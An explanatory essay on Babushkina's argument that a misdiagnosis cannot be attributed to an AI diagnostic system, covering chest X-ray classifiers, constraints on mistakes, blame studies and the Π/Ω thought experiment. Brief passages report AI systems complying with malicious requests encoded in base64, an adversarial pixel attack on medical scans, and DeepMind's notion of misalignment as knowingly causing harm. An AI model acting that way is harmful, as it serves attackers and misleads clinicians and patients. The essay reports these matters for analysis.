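# Dina Babushkina on whether a mistake in diagnosis can be attributed to an AI system

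## The question of who owns a wrong diagnosis

Dina Babushkina is a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. In *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis to an AI diagnostic system?* she considers a doctor who uses an AI system to help diagnose a patient and gets the diagnosis wrong. She argues that the mistake cannot be attributed to the system, and concludes that the people who use such systems need new duties to understand them. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper online on 9 August 2022 and in print in May 2023.

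Babushkina wrote the paper in response to growing enthusiasm for automated diagnosis among researchers and companies that sell diagnostic software. Some proposals have a program diagnose alone, while others pair it with a clinician but leave much of the cognitive work to the program. Both make human expertise marginal, and she wants to examine that tendency. She has doctorates in the history of philosophy and in ethics. Under her approach, which she calls "ethics-through-epistemology", one must understand how an AI system transforms information and how its output relates to knowledge before one can solve an ethical problem about it, so much of her argument depends on what the machine does.

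### What a chest X-ray classifier does

Babushkina discusses image classifiers built on deep neural networks (DNNs), which are programs with many layers of numerical weights that engineers adjust by running the program on examples. She reasons about a simplified, imaginary classifier. She refers readers to two real ones from Stanford University but does not examine their makers' claims about them.

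Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained the earlier of the two, CheXNet, a network of 121 layers. It takes one frontal chest X-ray as a 224 by 224 grid of brightness values. It outputs the probability of pneumonia and a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to that probability.

The network's weights come from training. The Stanford group used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, each labeled for up to 14 diseases, and treated images labeled "pneumonia" as positive examples and all others as negative. For each training image, the network produces a probability *p*, and a formula calculates a penalty from the gap between *p* and the label. When the label is positive, the penalty is proportional to −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. When the label is negative, the penalty is proportional to −log(1 − *p*). Positive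 images are rare, so the formula counts their penalties more heavily. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over many images. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network applies them to each new X-ray.

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, did something similar on a larger scale, with 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients. Their networks give a separate probability for each of 14 observations, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a fracture. These probabilities need not add up to 100%, since a patient can have several conditions at once.

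In both projects, software extracted the training labels from radiologists' written reports, so specialists did not label the images themselves. Irvin and colleagues had to add a rule so that their software would mark pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as uncertain rather than absent when a report contained the phrase "cannot exclude pneumothorax". According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such software remains unreliable with negations and hedged wording. A network trained on wrong labels can score well against test labels with the same flaws but fail in a hospital where the standard is agreement among radiologists.

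Rajpurkar and colleagues compared their network with four radiologists on 420 images, without giving either side the patients' histories. They used the F1 score, which balances the share of flagged cases that are right against the share of true cases that are flagged. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The Stanford group lists the missing histories among the limitations of the comparison, since a history of fever and cough can turn a vague finding into a diagnosis of pneumonia.

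These designs date from 2017 and 2019, and Babushkina's description of the machine covers only image classifiers. Hospitals now use AI for many other tasks, including drafting clinical notes, as Cambridge Judge Business School points out.

### Responsibility and the ownership of mistakes

Babushkina understands responsibility as a way of dealing with harm that results from one's actions. Responsible doctors prevent unnecessary harm and limit the harm they cannot avoid. When making a decision, they look for less harmful alternatives. If harm occurs anyway, they repair what they can, take steps to prevent it from happening again, and acknowledge the wrong.

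Patients can rationally expect a doctor to know the limits of her tools, because this knowledge is part of professional competence. In Babushkina's examples, a professional who takes an X-ray aims the beam at one part of the body and shields the rest, and a medicine comes with a maximum dose. Somebody had to learn how the beam or the drug works, and where it stops being safe, before anyone could write those rules. Babushkina sees no reason to exempt AI tools. Patients can also expect the doctor to be open about how she reached her conclusion and to explain her reasons, especially when something has gone wrong.

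All this requires somebody to own the mistake. Babushkina uses "ownership" to mean that the harmful event can be appropriately attributed to what an agent did, omitted or misapplied, where professional competence obliged her to do better. Suppose a doctor prescribes twice the maximum dose of a drug and the patient falls ill. Her job required her to know the limit, so the harm can be attributed to her. She is also the person who can change the prescription, explain what happened and check whether other patients are at risk.

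Babushkina calls a misdiagnosis a preventable mistake if one could reasonably have expected any properly trained professional to make the correct diagnosis. For example, a doctor makes a preventable mistake by diagnosing a cold in a patient with a fever, a cough and an X-ray that shows textbook signs of pneumonia. But if the patient has a disease that medicine has not yet described, a wrong diagnosis may be nobody's fault.

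The definition of ownership mentions an agent with professional obligations. A defender of machine responsibility could object that this decides the question in advance, because no program has a profession. The objection has some force, but Babushkina's case does not rest on the definition. She argues separately, from three constraints on when anyone can make a mistake, that software cannot make one.

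Philosophers more often approach responsibility and AI through metaphysics. They ask whether an artificial agent meets the necessary and sufficient conditions for moral agency, or whether to revise the concept so that machines can bear responsibility in some sense. Babushkina leaves that large debate to existing surveys. Asking about mistakes lets her start from a practice that medicine already has, with its own standards for what a competent person should have known.

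In a later paper, *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina gives a further reason for turning away from the usual debate. She imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal they have not seen, based only on the percentage a classifier gives for "dog". The adopter does not know that the classifier separates wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because every wolf picture in its training set had snow in it. We can ask who is to blame after the animal has hurt a child, or ask beforehand how to keep wolves out of the house. Babushkina thinks the ethics of AI has inherited from moral philosophy a heavy preoccupation with the first question, which on its own can suggest that we can only wait for harm and then distribute blame. The paper on diagnosis falls between the two questions. It is about attribution after the fact, but the attribution matters largely because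 prevention and repair depend on it.

Babushkina sets legal liability aside for a related reason. She thinks the law might narrow the problem to retribution and punishment. It could then make the AI system a legal person, hold the hospital's administration liable for introducing it, or compensate patients through an insurance scheme in which, in a sense, no one is at fault. A framework for responsible innovation from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum would widen the search to the researchers, developers and businesses behind the tool. Babushkina treats these as separate investigations. The insurance scheme could pay a patient in full without anyone finding out why the diagnosis was wrong, which helps explain why she wants something broader than the legal question.

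### Offloading and the blame vacuum

Babushkina worries most about offloading, which means treating the AI system itself as the wrongdoer. People then blame a "moral substitute", which is not the subject of any wrongdoing, instead of the person who should answer for the harm. A clinician might see a low probability of pneumonia on the screen, send the patient home and explain a week later that the system missed it. This may describe the output accurately, but it diverts attention from whether the clinician had any reason to rely on that number for that patient.

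Babushkina expects offloading where clinicians rely on an algorithm without assessing its limits or without understanding what its output means. She thinks automation makes this more likely because the less doctors take part in reaching a judgment, the less they feel it is theirs, and because marketing already presents the program as making the diagnosis. A hospital could try to counter this by distinguishing AI that assists doctors from AI that replaces them. Babushkina thinks this would help to some extent but expects "moral sloppiness" in practice, since even doctors who know the system is only an assistant may defer to it as an authority and stop regarding the decision as their own.

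If attributing the mistake to the system is unjustified, offloading leads to what she calls a blame vacuum, in which the AI system plays the part of the offender but cannot be an appropriate object of blame. She credits the term to her own earlier work, most likely *Robots to Blame?*, a contribution to the August 2020 Robophilosophy conference. There she discussed social robots that take over roles only persons used to fill. She argued that blaming a robot fails to satisfy the rational constraints on blame and on related attitudes and practices, such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment, and that blaming a robot is morally wrong in itself.

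*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) surveys several of the main philosophical accounts of blame, which make it easy to understand the charge that blaming an AI system is irrational. On some accounts, to blame someone is to judge that she has shown ill will; on others, it is to feel indignation or resentment towards her; on another, the main purpose of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. A chest X-ray classifier cannot bear ill will or feel sorry. The charge that blaming a robot is wrong in itself needs more support, since it would apply even where no guilty human escaped blame as a result. The argument about diagnosis does not depend on that charge, because offloading blame in that case does let a human who should answer for the harm escape.

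### Whom people blame

Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether people shift blame onto machines. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues, reports two studies. An adverse event is an unintended injury caused by medical management and not by the patient's disease. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the first study compared reactions to a hospital when an AI system, a human doctor or both caused the event. People held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. They were also more likely to file complaints and to consider legal action, according to the Institute of Metabolic Science, a second Cambridge department with researchers on the team.

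The second study varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In one arrangement, the AI did the main task and the doctor had a limited role overseeing it. In another, the AI produced an output first and the doctor reviewed it or built on it. In the third, which the researchers call interactive, the doctor incorporated the AI's input into her own independent assessment. Participants attributed significantly less responsibility to the hospital in the interactive arrangement and said they would be less likely to complain.

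These results seem to show the reverse of a blame vacuum, since the public held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved and did not accept the AI as an excuse. But they concern the hospital and do not show how much people blamed the AI itself. They also come from the public, whereas Babushkina worries mainly about what clinicians will tell themselves. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from *presenting* AI as part of a collaborative process. This would probably make Babushkina uneasy, because a hospital could do so and receive fewer complaints without its doctors understanding the system any better.

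Older work looked directly at blame on the machine. Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people in the United States a short story in which Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and the weather either washed the pollution away or made it severe enough to sicken people nearby. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and what Jarvis knew and wanted.

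People judged the action about equally wrong whichever kind of agent performed it. Blame depended mostly on whether Jarvis knew of the danger (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.219) and only a little on what kind of agent Jarvis was (0.038). Participants meant it literally when they attributed knowledge to the robot. When they could say instead that it merely "had information", or put "knew" in quotation marks, they did not prefer the weaker wording for the robot any more than for the human. So many people will treat a machine as something that can be guilty, which is a precondition for offloading. Stuart and Kneer also cite earlier research in which people who blamed an AI system more blamed its owners, users or designers less, which is very close to what Babushkina describes.

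One result goes against her worry. Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, and in the cases with harm they blamed it less than the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real damage makes people look for a human who can take responsibility. This explanation is appealing and fits the hospital findings well, but the statistical support is thin because the drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). A story about fertilizer also differs considerably from a diagnosis in a radiology department. Together, the two projects make it doubtful that patients would readily let a hospital avoid responsibility by blaming its software, but they barely address the doctor who privately blames the software.

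Babushkina asks whether blaming an AI system for a wrong diagnosis could be justified, regardless of whom people actually blame. She considers two views of what an AI system is. If it is a tool, she argues, its failures do not meet the constraints on mistakes, and at most an error can be attributed to it. If it is more than a tool, those who hold this view must explain what it is and show that its calculations can replace a diagnosis without significant loss. She disputes that they can by comparing two imaginary diagnosticians, Π and Ω.

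## Telling a mistake from an error

Before deciding whether an AI system can be said to have made a mistake in diagnosis, Babushkina asks which failures count as mistakes. She uses "error" for any gap between the actual result and the true or expected one, so comparing the two is enough to identify an error. A "mistake" is a failure that can be traced to an agent's own cognitive states, because the agent knew too little or misused what they knew.

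A doctor can make a mistake by overlooking a relevant symptom, or by explaining it with a regularity irrelevant to the case. She can also reason badly, for example by concluding that a patient has a disease because he might have it, or because people like him often do. Babushkina calls such a fallacy "an error in reasoning", so she does not use her own terms strictly, and everyday English barely distinguishes "mistake" from "error". Her distinction is best read as a stipulated one, based on whether there is someone whose thinking went wrong.

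### Three constraints on mistakes

Babushkina places three constraints on attributing a mistake to an agent:

- (1) An agent is mistaken about X if and only if she aims at a correct judgment or belief about X and fails.
- (2.a) An agent can make a mistake only if she could deviate from the "resolution path", or procedure, that guarantees the correct result.
- (2.b) One may put a failure down to an agent's mistake only if she was at liberty to deviate from the predetermined resolution path.

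She calls constraint 1 epistemic, and 2.a and 2.b rational.

Her example for constraint 1 is a man who says that an acquaintance stole his wallet, when he left it at home. If he sincerely believes in the theft, he is mistaken. If he knows where the wallet is, he is lying. If he does not care what happened, he is bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word, or trying to manipulate someone. His statement departs from the facts in the same way each time. But only the sincere man has a belief that someone could correct by telling him where the wallet is, after which he could withdraw the accusation.

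Constraint 1 is broad enough to include a doctor who misdiagnoses a disease that medicine has not yet described. She aims at the truth and fails, so she is mistaken, although no training would have helped her. A person can therefore be mistaken in this sense without being incompetent.

Babushkina presents 2.a as a matter of logic. If a procedure guarantees the right answer and an agent can do nothing except follow it, the agent will always be right. She compares the agent to a hamster in a wheel, which cannot veer left or right. If the result is still wrong, something else must be the cause, perhaps a third party who changed the conditions so that the procedure no longer applied.

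For 2.b, Babushkina returns to the wallet example. This time a hypnotist has planted the belief in the theft, and the man neither knows this nor could have prevented it. The failure comes from his own cognitive state, but he was not free to depart from it, so she concludes that he can be excused. She reasons that attributing a mistake to someone allows others to blame him, correct his belief or even punish him, and that these responses make sense only if the failure came from beliefs, decisions or actions under his control.

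### Does a fixed path rule out mistakes?

Babushkina thinks that if AI systems are tools, using one in diagnosis is like ordering a laboratory test. A tool has no beliefs and does not aim at the truth, so it fails constraint 1. It is also not free to depart from its function, and people value a good tool partly because it is predictable. She concludes that tools err and lead the people who rely on them into mistakes, but do not make mistakes themselves. In the abstract of *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis* (2022), she rests this conclusion on the rational constraints alone, which are the weaker part of her case.

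A trained classifier with fixed weights cannot deviate from its path. But 2.a is about a path that *guarantees the correct result*, and a classifier's path does not. The Stanford pneumonia network followed its path on every test image and still fell far short of a perfect score. Taken literally, 2.a excludes only infallible devices, and nobody would attribute a mistake to those anyway.

In 2.b, Babushkina replaces the path that guarantees success with one that is merely predetermined. This version does cover the classifier, but it is hard to say what liberty a doctor has that a classifier lacks, since a doctor's brain presumably obeys physical laws too. In his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) separated "rules of conduct", such as stopping at a red light, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature as they apply to a human body. People plainly have no complete set of rules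 of conduct, but Turing saw no way to establish that they have no complete set of laws of behaviour. If liberty meant freedom from those laws, 2.b might excuse every doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis.

A footnote in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* points to a more modest kind of liberty. Babushkina holds there that people who rely on AI remain free because they can obtain the relevant information, unless someone deliberately deceives or forces them. She also thinks people can deserve blame for bad habits, because they can in principle revise these patterns of thought and action. On this interpretation, an agent is at liberty if she can reconsider in light of what she learns. A doctor who doubts the reading of an X-ray can order a second one, but a classifier with fixed weights can only repeat the same calculation. If engineers retrain it, they are the ones who reconsider. Adding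 a random element would not help, since it would vary the calculation without giving the classifier control over it.

This rescues 2.b for the image classifiers Babushkina has in mind. It would work less well for newer AI agents that check their work partway through a task and discard a first answer. Anyone applying 2.b to them would have to explain why discarding an answer this way does not count as reconsidering.

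The hypnosis case raises a separate problem. An excuse normally presupposes something to excuse. The hypnotized man sincerely believes a falsehood, and it would be natural to tell him, "You're mistaken, your wallet is at home." Constraint 1 also implies that he is mistaken, because he aims at the truth and fails. Yet Babushkina says that a failure must meet condition 2.b to *qualify* as a mistake on the agent's part, and his failure does not meet it.

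We could reconcile the two by separating being mistaken from making a mistake. The man is mistaken, but he did not make a mistake, because the hypnotist produced the belief. Babushkina's wording allows this distinction, since she writes of being "mistaken" in constraint 1 and of making a mistake in 2.a. But then a classifier's lack of liberty shows only that it is in the hypnotized man's position. It would have an excuse but could still be mistaken.

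To show that a classifier is not even mistaken, Babushkina needs constraint 1 and the claim that a classifier does not aim at the truth. Training pushes the network towards correct labels, but the engineers chose that target, and once training ends nothing in the network responds to whether its outputs are true. Babushkina does not argue for the claim at length, but it seems safe to assume for a chest X-ray classifier. Her practical conclusion does not depend on it, because blaming something that always has an excuse is no more appropriate than blaming something that cannot be mistaken.

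### How a tool's result goes wrong

If the tool did not make a mistake, the wrong result needs another explanation, and Babushkina offers two broad ones. In the first, nothing is wrong with the tool, but somebody misapplied it or calibrated it imprecisely, and the mistake is the user's. In the second, the tool is inaccurate or broken, and "error" is the more appropriate word. Her example is a digital blood pressure monitor with a low battery. If the monitor shows a normal reading for a patient whose pressure is dangerously high, the gap between the reading and the actual pressure is an error. If a nurse saw the battery warning and ignored it, the nurse made a mistake in addition to the monitor's error.

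With AI, Babushkina counts the following as misapplication:

- a bug that comes from a programmer's mistake in syntax, data type or function request
- an unsuitable choice of network architecture or activation function (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output)
- a trained model that someone runs on the wrong type of data
- a network that someone applies to cases its training set did not represent.

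Babushkina classifies a model as a faulty tool if its programmer did not properly validate it by checking how well it performs on data it was not trained on.

The sorting is a little odd. A bug makes a program faulty, so it seems to belong with the low battery, and the programmer who wrote it is not a user in the sense that a clinician is. Babushkina may be thinking of programmers as users of their programming tools. But skipping validation is also something a programmer does wrong, and she puts that in the other category. It would be clearer to ask, for each case, whether the tool was in good order and who, if anyone, should have known better.

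The second question is hardest when the data are unlike the training data. A seller could truthfully advertise a high success rate for the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them, because it did well on pictures composed like those in its training set. But it would fail on a wolf standing on grass. Whether the user has made a mistake depends on whether she could have found out that the classifier relied on snow. If the seller deliberately hid this, Babushkina's exception for deception would apply.

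*High-reward, high-risk technologies*, an ethical and legal account of AI in healthcare, sorts medical AI failures along lines similar to Babushkina's, into coding errors, problems with the quality of training data, and misuse. It also describes an attack in which someone adds pixels to a medical scan so that a network wrongly detects cancer. This attack fits Babushkina's remark about a third party who changes the conditions, but it fits neither of her explanations, since the tool works as built and the clinician uses it as intended.

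*Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* applies a comparable scheme to 17 disputes over AI systems that help diagnose children. It attributes seven to defects in the algorithm, seven to improper use by a hospital or doctor, two to biased training data and one to a combination of factors. In 11 of the 17, its researchers judged that the wrong party had been held liable, for example a hospital when the algorithm was defective. The sample is very small, and only 12 of the disputes concerned misdiagnosis, but the results suggest that people can attribute a failure to the wrong source even when everyone agrees that a human or a company must answer for the harm.

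### Why errors by AI are graver

A failure can be serious even if it is classed as an error rather than a mistake. Babushkina thinks AI differs from other tools in the harm its errors can do. One reason is opacity, since it is notoriously hard to explain how a deep neural network reached its output. The network may also be highly reliable only within a certain context, and finding the limits of that context is another problem.

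Another reason is automation. An automated decision is insensitive to the details of individual cases, and if a case does not fit the model, it is "so much worse for the case". A network also processes enormous amounts of data quickly, so it can repeat a wrong or unfair result across all of it before anyone notices.

None of these features is unique to AI. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and a contaminated batch of test kits can give many clinics wrong results at once. AI is unusual in combining them. A classifier with a blind spot for one kind of shadow will miss that shadow in every hospital that has installed the software, while a radiologist would miss it only on the films she reads.

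Some patients hold AI to the standard Babushkina sets for a good tool, which is that one can depend on it. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI system. They thought that to err is human, and most expected healthcare technology to make no mistakes at all. Two pointed out that an AI system's failures could be catastrophic because they are systematic, while a single radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. Unlike Babushkina, the women talked freely of AI making "mistakes".

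### Turing's errors of conclusion

The idea that machines cannot make mistakes is much older than medical AI. Turing included "make mistakes" in a list of things that people said no machine would ever do. He thought the claim confused two kinds of mistake. An "error of functioning" happens when a mechanical or electrical fault stops a machine from behaving as designed. An "error of conclusion" happens when the machine's output, taken as a statement, is false. The abstract machines that philosophers often discuss never break down by definition, so in that sense they can never make mistakes. But a machine in perfect order can still make errors of conclusion. It could type "0 = 1" repeatedly, or it could draw conclusions by induction from past cases, a method that must sometimes give wrong results.

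A trained classifier closely resembles Turing's inductive machine. If a hospital buys a validated network that detects 95% of pneumonias, and uses it on the kind of patient it was built for, it will still miss about five pneumonias in every hundred, even though nobody misapplied the network and it is not broken. Babushkina's two explanations do not cover this case, although it may be the most common way for a good classifier to be wrong. She says that several explanations are possible, so her list need not be complete.

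Joe Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, and that neither is a distinct kind of computational malfunction. At first sight this supports Babushkina's view, because it would leave no failure to attribute to the machine itself. But the network's five missed cases are not obviously hardware problems or programming errors.

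Babushkina can accept Turing's distinction and deny that it shows that machines make mistakes in her sense. An error of conclusion is a gap between an output and the truth, which she calls an error. Turing notes that such errors arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output signals. For example, a network might give a patient with pneumonia a 10% probability of having it. This output is false if the clinician reads it as "no pneumonia", but it may be exactly right if the clinician reads it as "about one in ten patients with such an image has pneumonia", since this patient would be the one in ten.

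Turing also imagined a machine that deliberately gives wrong answers to arithmetic problems so that an interrogator will take it for a human. He called these answers mistakes, but they could not be mistakes under constraint 1, because the machine would not be aiming at the right answer. They would be closer to the lie about the wallet.

### Defining a mistake by what the system did not know

AI developers have since given the word a technical meaning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. They call a harmful output a mistake if the AI system did not know that the output would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. If the system did know, they call the failure misalignment.

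Shah and colleagues define "know" very broadly. A system knows about a factor if it could in principle predict that factor, which means the factor must be present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it. Shah and colleagues call such factors intrinsic reasons, and they call factors in the system's surroundings extrinsic reasons. If a chatbot tells a joke about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the harm has an extrinsic reason and the joke is a mistake. Their medical example is a system that has access only to digital records, while practitioners pass on key information by word of mouth.

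By this definition, an X-ray classifier that misses pneumonia because nobody gave it the patient's history of fever has made a mistake. The wolf classifier apparently has not, because its reliance on snow is present in its weights and training pictures. Any resulting harm would count as misalignment, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a loan system biased against minorities. Babushkina would call both outputs errors and look for a person who should have known about the missing history or the snow.

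Both definitions connect mistakes with missing knowledge, but Shah and colleagues use theirs to choose between remedies. Where a system lacked information or ability, they recommend making it more capable, testing it, checking its actions before they take effect and deploying it in stages. These remedies don't require the system to aim at the truth or to deserve blame. Babushkina could add that their standard for "knowing" is too low to support an attribution of responsibility, since by a similar standard a blood pressure monitor with a voltage sensor would know that its battery was low.

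*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) shows how engineers can use psychological vocabulary without this difficulty. It classifies some failures of AI agents as "cognitive errors", which it defines as observable flaws in output or behavior, without assuming human-like cognition. For example, some systems comply with a malicious request if the user encodes it in base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. The paper treats this as a failure of understanding because the system did not recognize the request. The label helps investigators find similar failures, and in Babushkina's terms it describes an error.

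### Blame without a mistake

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2024), Hannah Altehenger and Menges argue that there can be a point in blaming an AI system even if it did nothing blameworthy. They think people have a *pro tanto* reason to blame AI systems, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. In their view, blame does several valuable things, and people have some reason to extend it to a new kind of target if it would still do enough of them. They restrict the argument to systems that have something like beliefs and goals and act on them. A bare image classifier might not qualify, though they mention diagnostic devices among the systems that make the question pressing.

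They accept that blame cannot make an AI system suffer as it supposedly deserves, and they doubt that this would be valuable anyway. But blame could change a system's future behavior, if engineers reprogram it in response or it learns from the feedback. Blame's other functions don't require the target to understand anything. People still condemn dead slaveholders, which helps the living think about right and wrong. Similarly, someone who blames a self-driving car for putting speed before pedestrians' safety can start a conversation about what is acceptable, protest, and show others where she stands. Blame also lets people adjust their relationships, as when they stop trusting a ferry company after an accident.

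Altehenger and Menges's argument does not require AI systems to be blameworthy. Blaming someone who does not deserve it is usually wrong, largely because blame hurts. That objection does not apply to an AI system if blame cannot hurt it.

Babushkina could reply that several of these functions do not need blame. After recording enough errors, a hospital can retrain a classifier or stop using it, just as it can discard an unreliable blood pressure monitor. Conversation, protest and signaling are harder to replace, but a patient can direct them at the hospital or the manufacturer, which can answer. Her constraints also concern whether something did wrong, and the usefulness of blaming it does not show that it did.

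The two sides agree most about the danger of shielding a human culprit, which is central to Babushkina's worry about a blame vacuum. Altehenger and Menges call the worry valid and allow that it can outweigh the reason to blame the system. They add that sometimes no human will be blameworthy, and that sometimes a victim needs immediate support when the real culprit can't be reached. In diagnosis, there is usually a clinician who can be reached and who had a duty to know the limits of her tools, so a hospital is one of the places where their reason to blame the system is most likely to be outweighed. That reason is stronger where the clinician met her duty and the patient was one of the five in a hundred, but Babushkina could answer that nobody then made a preventable mistake, and that the patient is owed an explanation and treatment rather than a culprit.

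## Testing whether the system's output is a diagnosis

A defender of machine responsibility can avoid Babushkina's argument about tools by denying that AI systems are tools, but she thinks they then take on two burdens of proof. First, they must explain what the system is instead and why that makes it capable of owning mistakes. She puts this burden on them because an AI system is one technology among others, and technologies do not have the standing of persons by default. Second, they must prove that the system's calculations can replace a diagnosis "without any significant loss to the purpose and quality" of the procedure, in the words of the abstract of *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis*.

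Babushkina spends most of the paper on the second burden, which she thinks would remain even if the system were a person. Attributing a wrong diagnosis to the system assumes that failing at its task is the same as failing to diagnose. She tests this assumption by considering a human doing the same task.

### Agent Π and the comparison filter

The patient, T, can travel between possible worlds. He is tired, his chest hurts and he has trouble breathing. He first visits a world where people have modified their brains to compute exactly as an image-classifying network does. His diagnostician there, agent Π, gets his condition wrong.

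Two other people have prepared Π's work. Agent Λ collected images and filed each under a label such as "condition x", using criteria she has not shared. Agent K then made a "comparison filter", a step that stands for training the network. K could not read the images and did not know what the labels meant, so she assumed that Λ had labeled everything correctly. She started with roughly random weights and adjusted the filter little by little until it matched images to their labels, much as the Stanford group trained its networks. Babushkina calls this method backpropagation, though strictly speaking the term refers only to the step that works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the gap between output and label.

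Π receives the finished filter and a set of stored patterns. She scans T's X-ray millimeter by millimeter, gives each segment a color value from 0 to 1 and averages the values over larger areas. She then compares the resulting map with the patterns and reports that T's image is 10% similar to the pattern for condition x, 40% to the one for y and 50% to the one for w. Babushkina adds that each figure describes similarity to a pattern that K calculated from images Λ had given that label. If Λ had confused two diseases, Π would report the same figures.

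Π does not know that the image is an X-ray or that it shows lungs. She cannot check the labels or find out whether the collection included anyone like T. She never sees him or hears about his symptoms, and she cannot consult a colleague or try another method.

Babushkina's story simplifies how classifiers work in two ways, neither of which affects her argument. K reconstructs the original images from her filter, whereas a classifier like the Stanford ones only has to produce the labels. A network also stores weights, not a finished pattern that someone could take out and lay beside an X-ray.

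Babushkina's percentages add up to 100, unlike those of the CheXpert networks. Classifiers that must divide 100% among their labels commonly use the softmax formula. The network gives each label a score *z*, and the label's share is *e* to the power *z*, divided by the sum of these powers over all labels. Scores of 0, 1.39 and 1.61 give powers of about 1, 4 and 5, so the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. The shares would still add up to 100% if T's trouble came from his heart and he had none of the three lung conditions. This illustrates her remark that T can learn from Π only how his lungs compare with a few conditions that someone else selected.

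### Three meanings of pattern recognition

Doctors recognize patterns too, so it may seem natural to say that Π tried to diagnose T and failed. Babushkina replies that "pattern recognition" covers several tasks, each with its own standard of success:

- finding any similarity at all between T's image and other images, relevant or not
- picking out a combination of elements in T's image that connects it to a pattern someone has already established
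- solving the patient's problem, by answering the question "What is wrong with me?"

Π cannot fail to find a similarity. Looking for one is not her task, because she has no access to the reference images. If she had access, she would always find something, because her method does not separate essential features from the background, and everything resembles everything else at a high enough level of abstraction. Babushkina mentions AI art that reads Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* into a photograph of a city.

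Π can fail to match a given pattern, but Babushkina does not attribute this failure to Π, who had no part in making the patterns and cannot depart from the filter's settings. If the connection to the right label is too weak, the fault lies in the reference images or the filter.

To solve T's problem, Π would have to think of possible explanations, decide which to pursue first and test them. She has no means of doing any of this. Babushkina concludes that it makes no sense to say that Π failed to solve T's problem, because she never tried to.

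This conclusion depends on a distinction between an external criterion of success, which is what an observer hoped to get from the system, and an internal criterion, which is set by the task the system actually carries out. Babushkina thinks an external expectation is justified only if it fits the internal criterion. A hospital may hope that its classifier will find out what is wrong with patients, but the classifier's task is to match images to labels. On this view, a poor match is not a mistaken diagnosis, even if it disappoints the hospital.

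### Agent Ω and what a diagnosis is for

T then visits agent Ω, who always follows the best practices described in the medical literature. For Babushkina, a diagnosis is a procedure for explaining the patient's symptoms, where possible by their underlying causes. Its purpose is to remove the cause, or to make the condition understandable enough that the patient can live with it. The disease name that the procedure produces is a diagnosis only in a narrower sense.

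Ω begins with T's history. She asks about the symptom that brought him in, about others that often accompany it, and about parts of the body that seem unrelated, since the disease may have started there. She also considers his earlier illnesses, family, work and habits. Babushkina quotes a 1990 textbook's estimate that about two-thirds of diagnoses can be made from the history alone. Ω then examines T's body. If her findings are typical of a disease, she may be able to diagnose him at once. Otherwise, she forms a hypothesis and orders tests. She must then interpret the results for T in particular, because even a correct laboratory value does not help him without that interpretation.

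Ω can fail too, whether or not she is at fault. Either way, she has failed to explain T's symptoms, which Π never attempted.

If Π's work replaced Ω's, T would lose any assurance that the result explains how he feels. He might also lose his say in what medicine is for. Whoever chooses the conditions on Π's list might include only immediate threats to life. T might care more about an illness that will appear in twenty years, or a chronic condition that makes him itch. Babushkina also expects complex cases to go undiagnosed because they don't fit the patterns, while easy ones that suit the tool get attention.

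Ω's procedure has safeguards against misdiagnosis that Π's lacks. Ω can doubt her first idea, check it by examining T, ask a colleague and let T contest it. Π cannot tell how wrong she is likely to be. Babushkina thinks T could give informed consent only if Π told him this and that his case might be unlike those in the collection.

### How far the comparison holds

Babushkina concedes, only for the sake of argument, that attributing a failed match to Π would seem justifiable if Π also did K's work and the cause was within Π's control. This concession could weaken her case. Wrong labels from Λ would still excuse Π, as would a collection that did not represent patients like T.

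The concession matters because a defender could say that the "AI system" includes its training. Π could then no longer use the excuse that someone else made the filter. But the only failure attributable to the combined agent would be a failure to match images to labels, which Babushkina distinguishes from a failure to diagnose. K is also freer than the training procedure K represents. A human K could notice something odd and start again, while backpropagation runs on the labels, penalty formula and stopping rule that engineers choose. The liberty constraint (2.b) would therefore excuse the training procedure for the same reason it excuses the trained network.

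Radiologists are a harder case for Babushkina. A radiologist may read T's X-ray without meeting him, and her report may not explain his fatigue. If she overlooks an obvious pneumonia, most people would still say that she made a mistake in T's diagnosis. So an agent can make a mistake in a diagnosis after doing only part of the work, and the narrowness of Π's task does not by itself show that Π made no such mistake. Babushkina could answer that the radiologist knows she is looking at lungs, wants to find out whether T has pneumonia and can ask for his history. That seems right, but this answer relies on the first constraint on mistakes, which requires an agent to aim at the truth.

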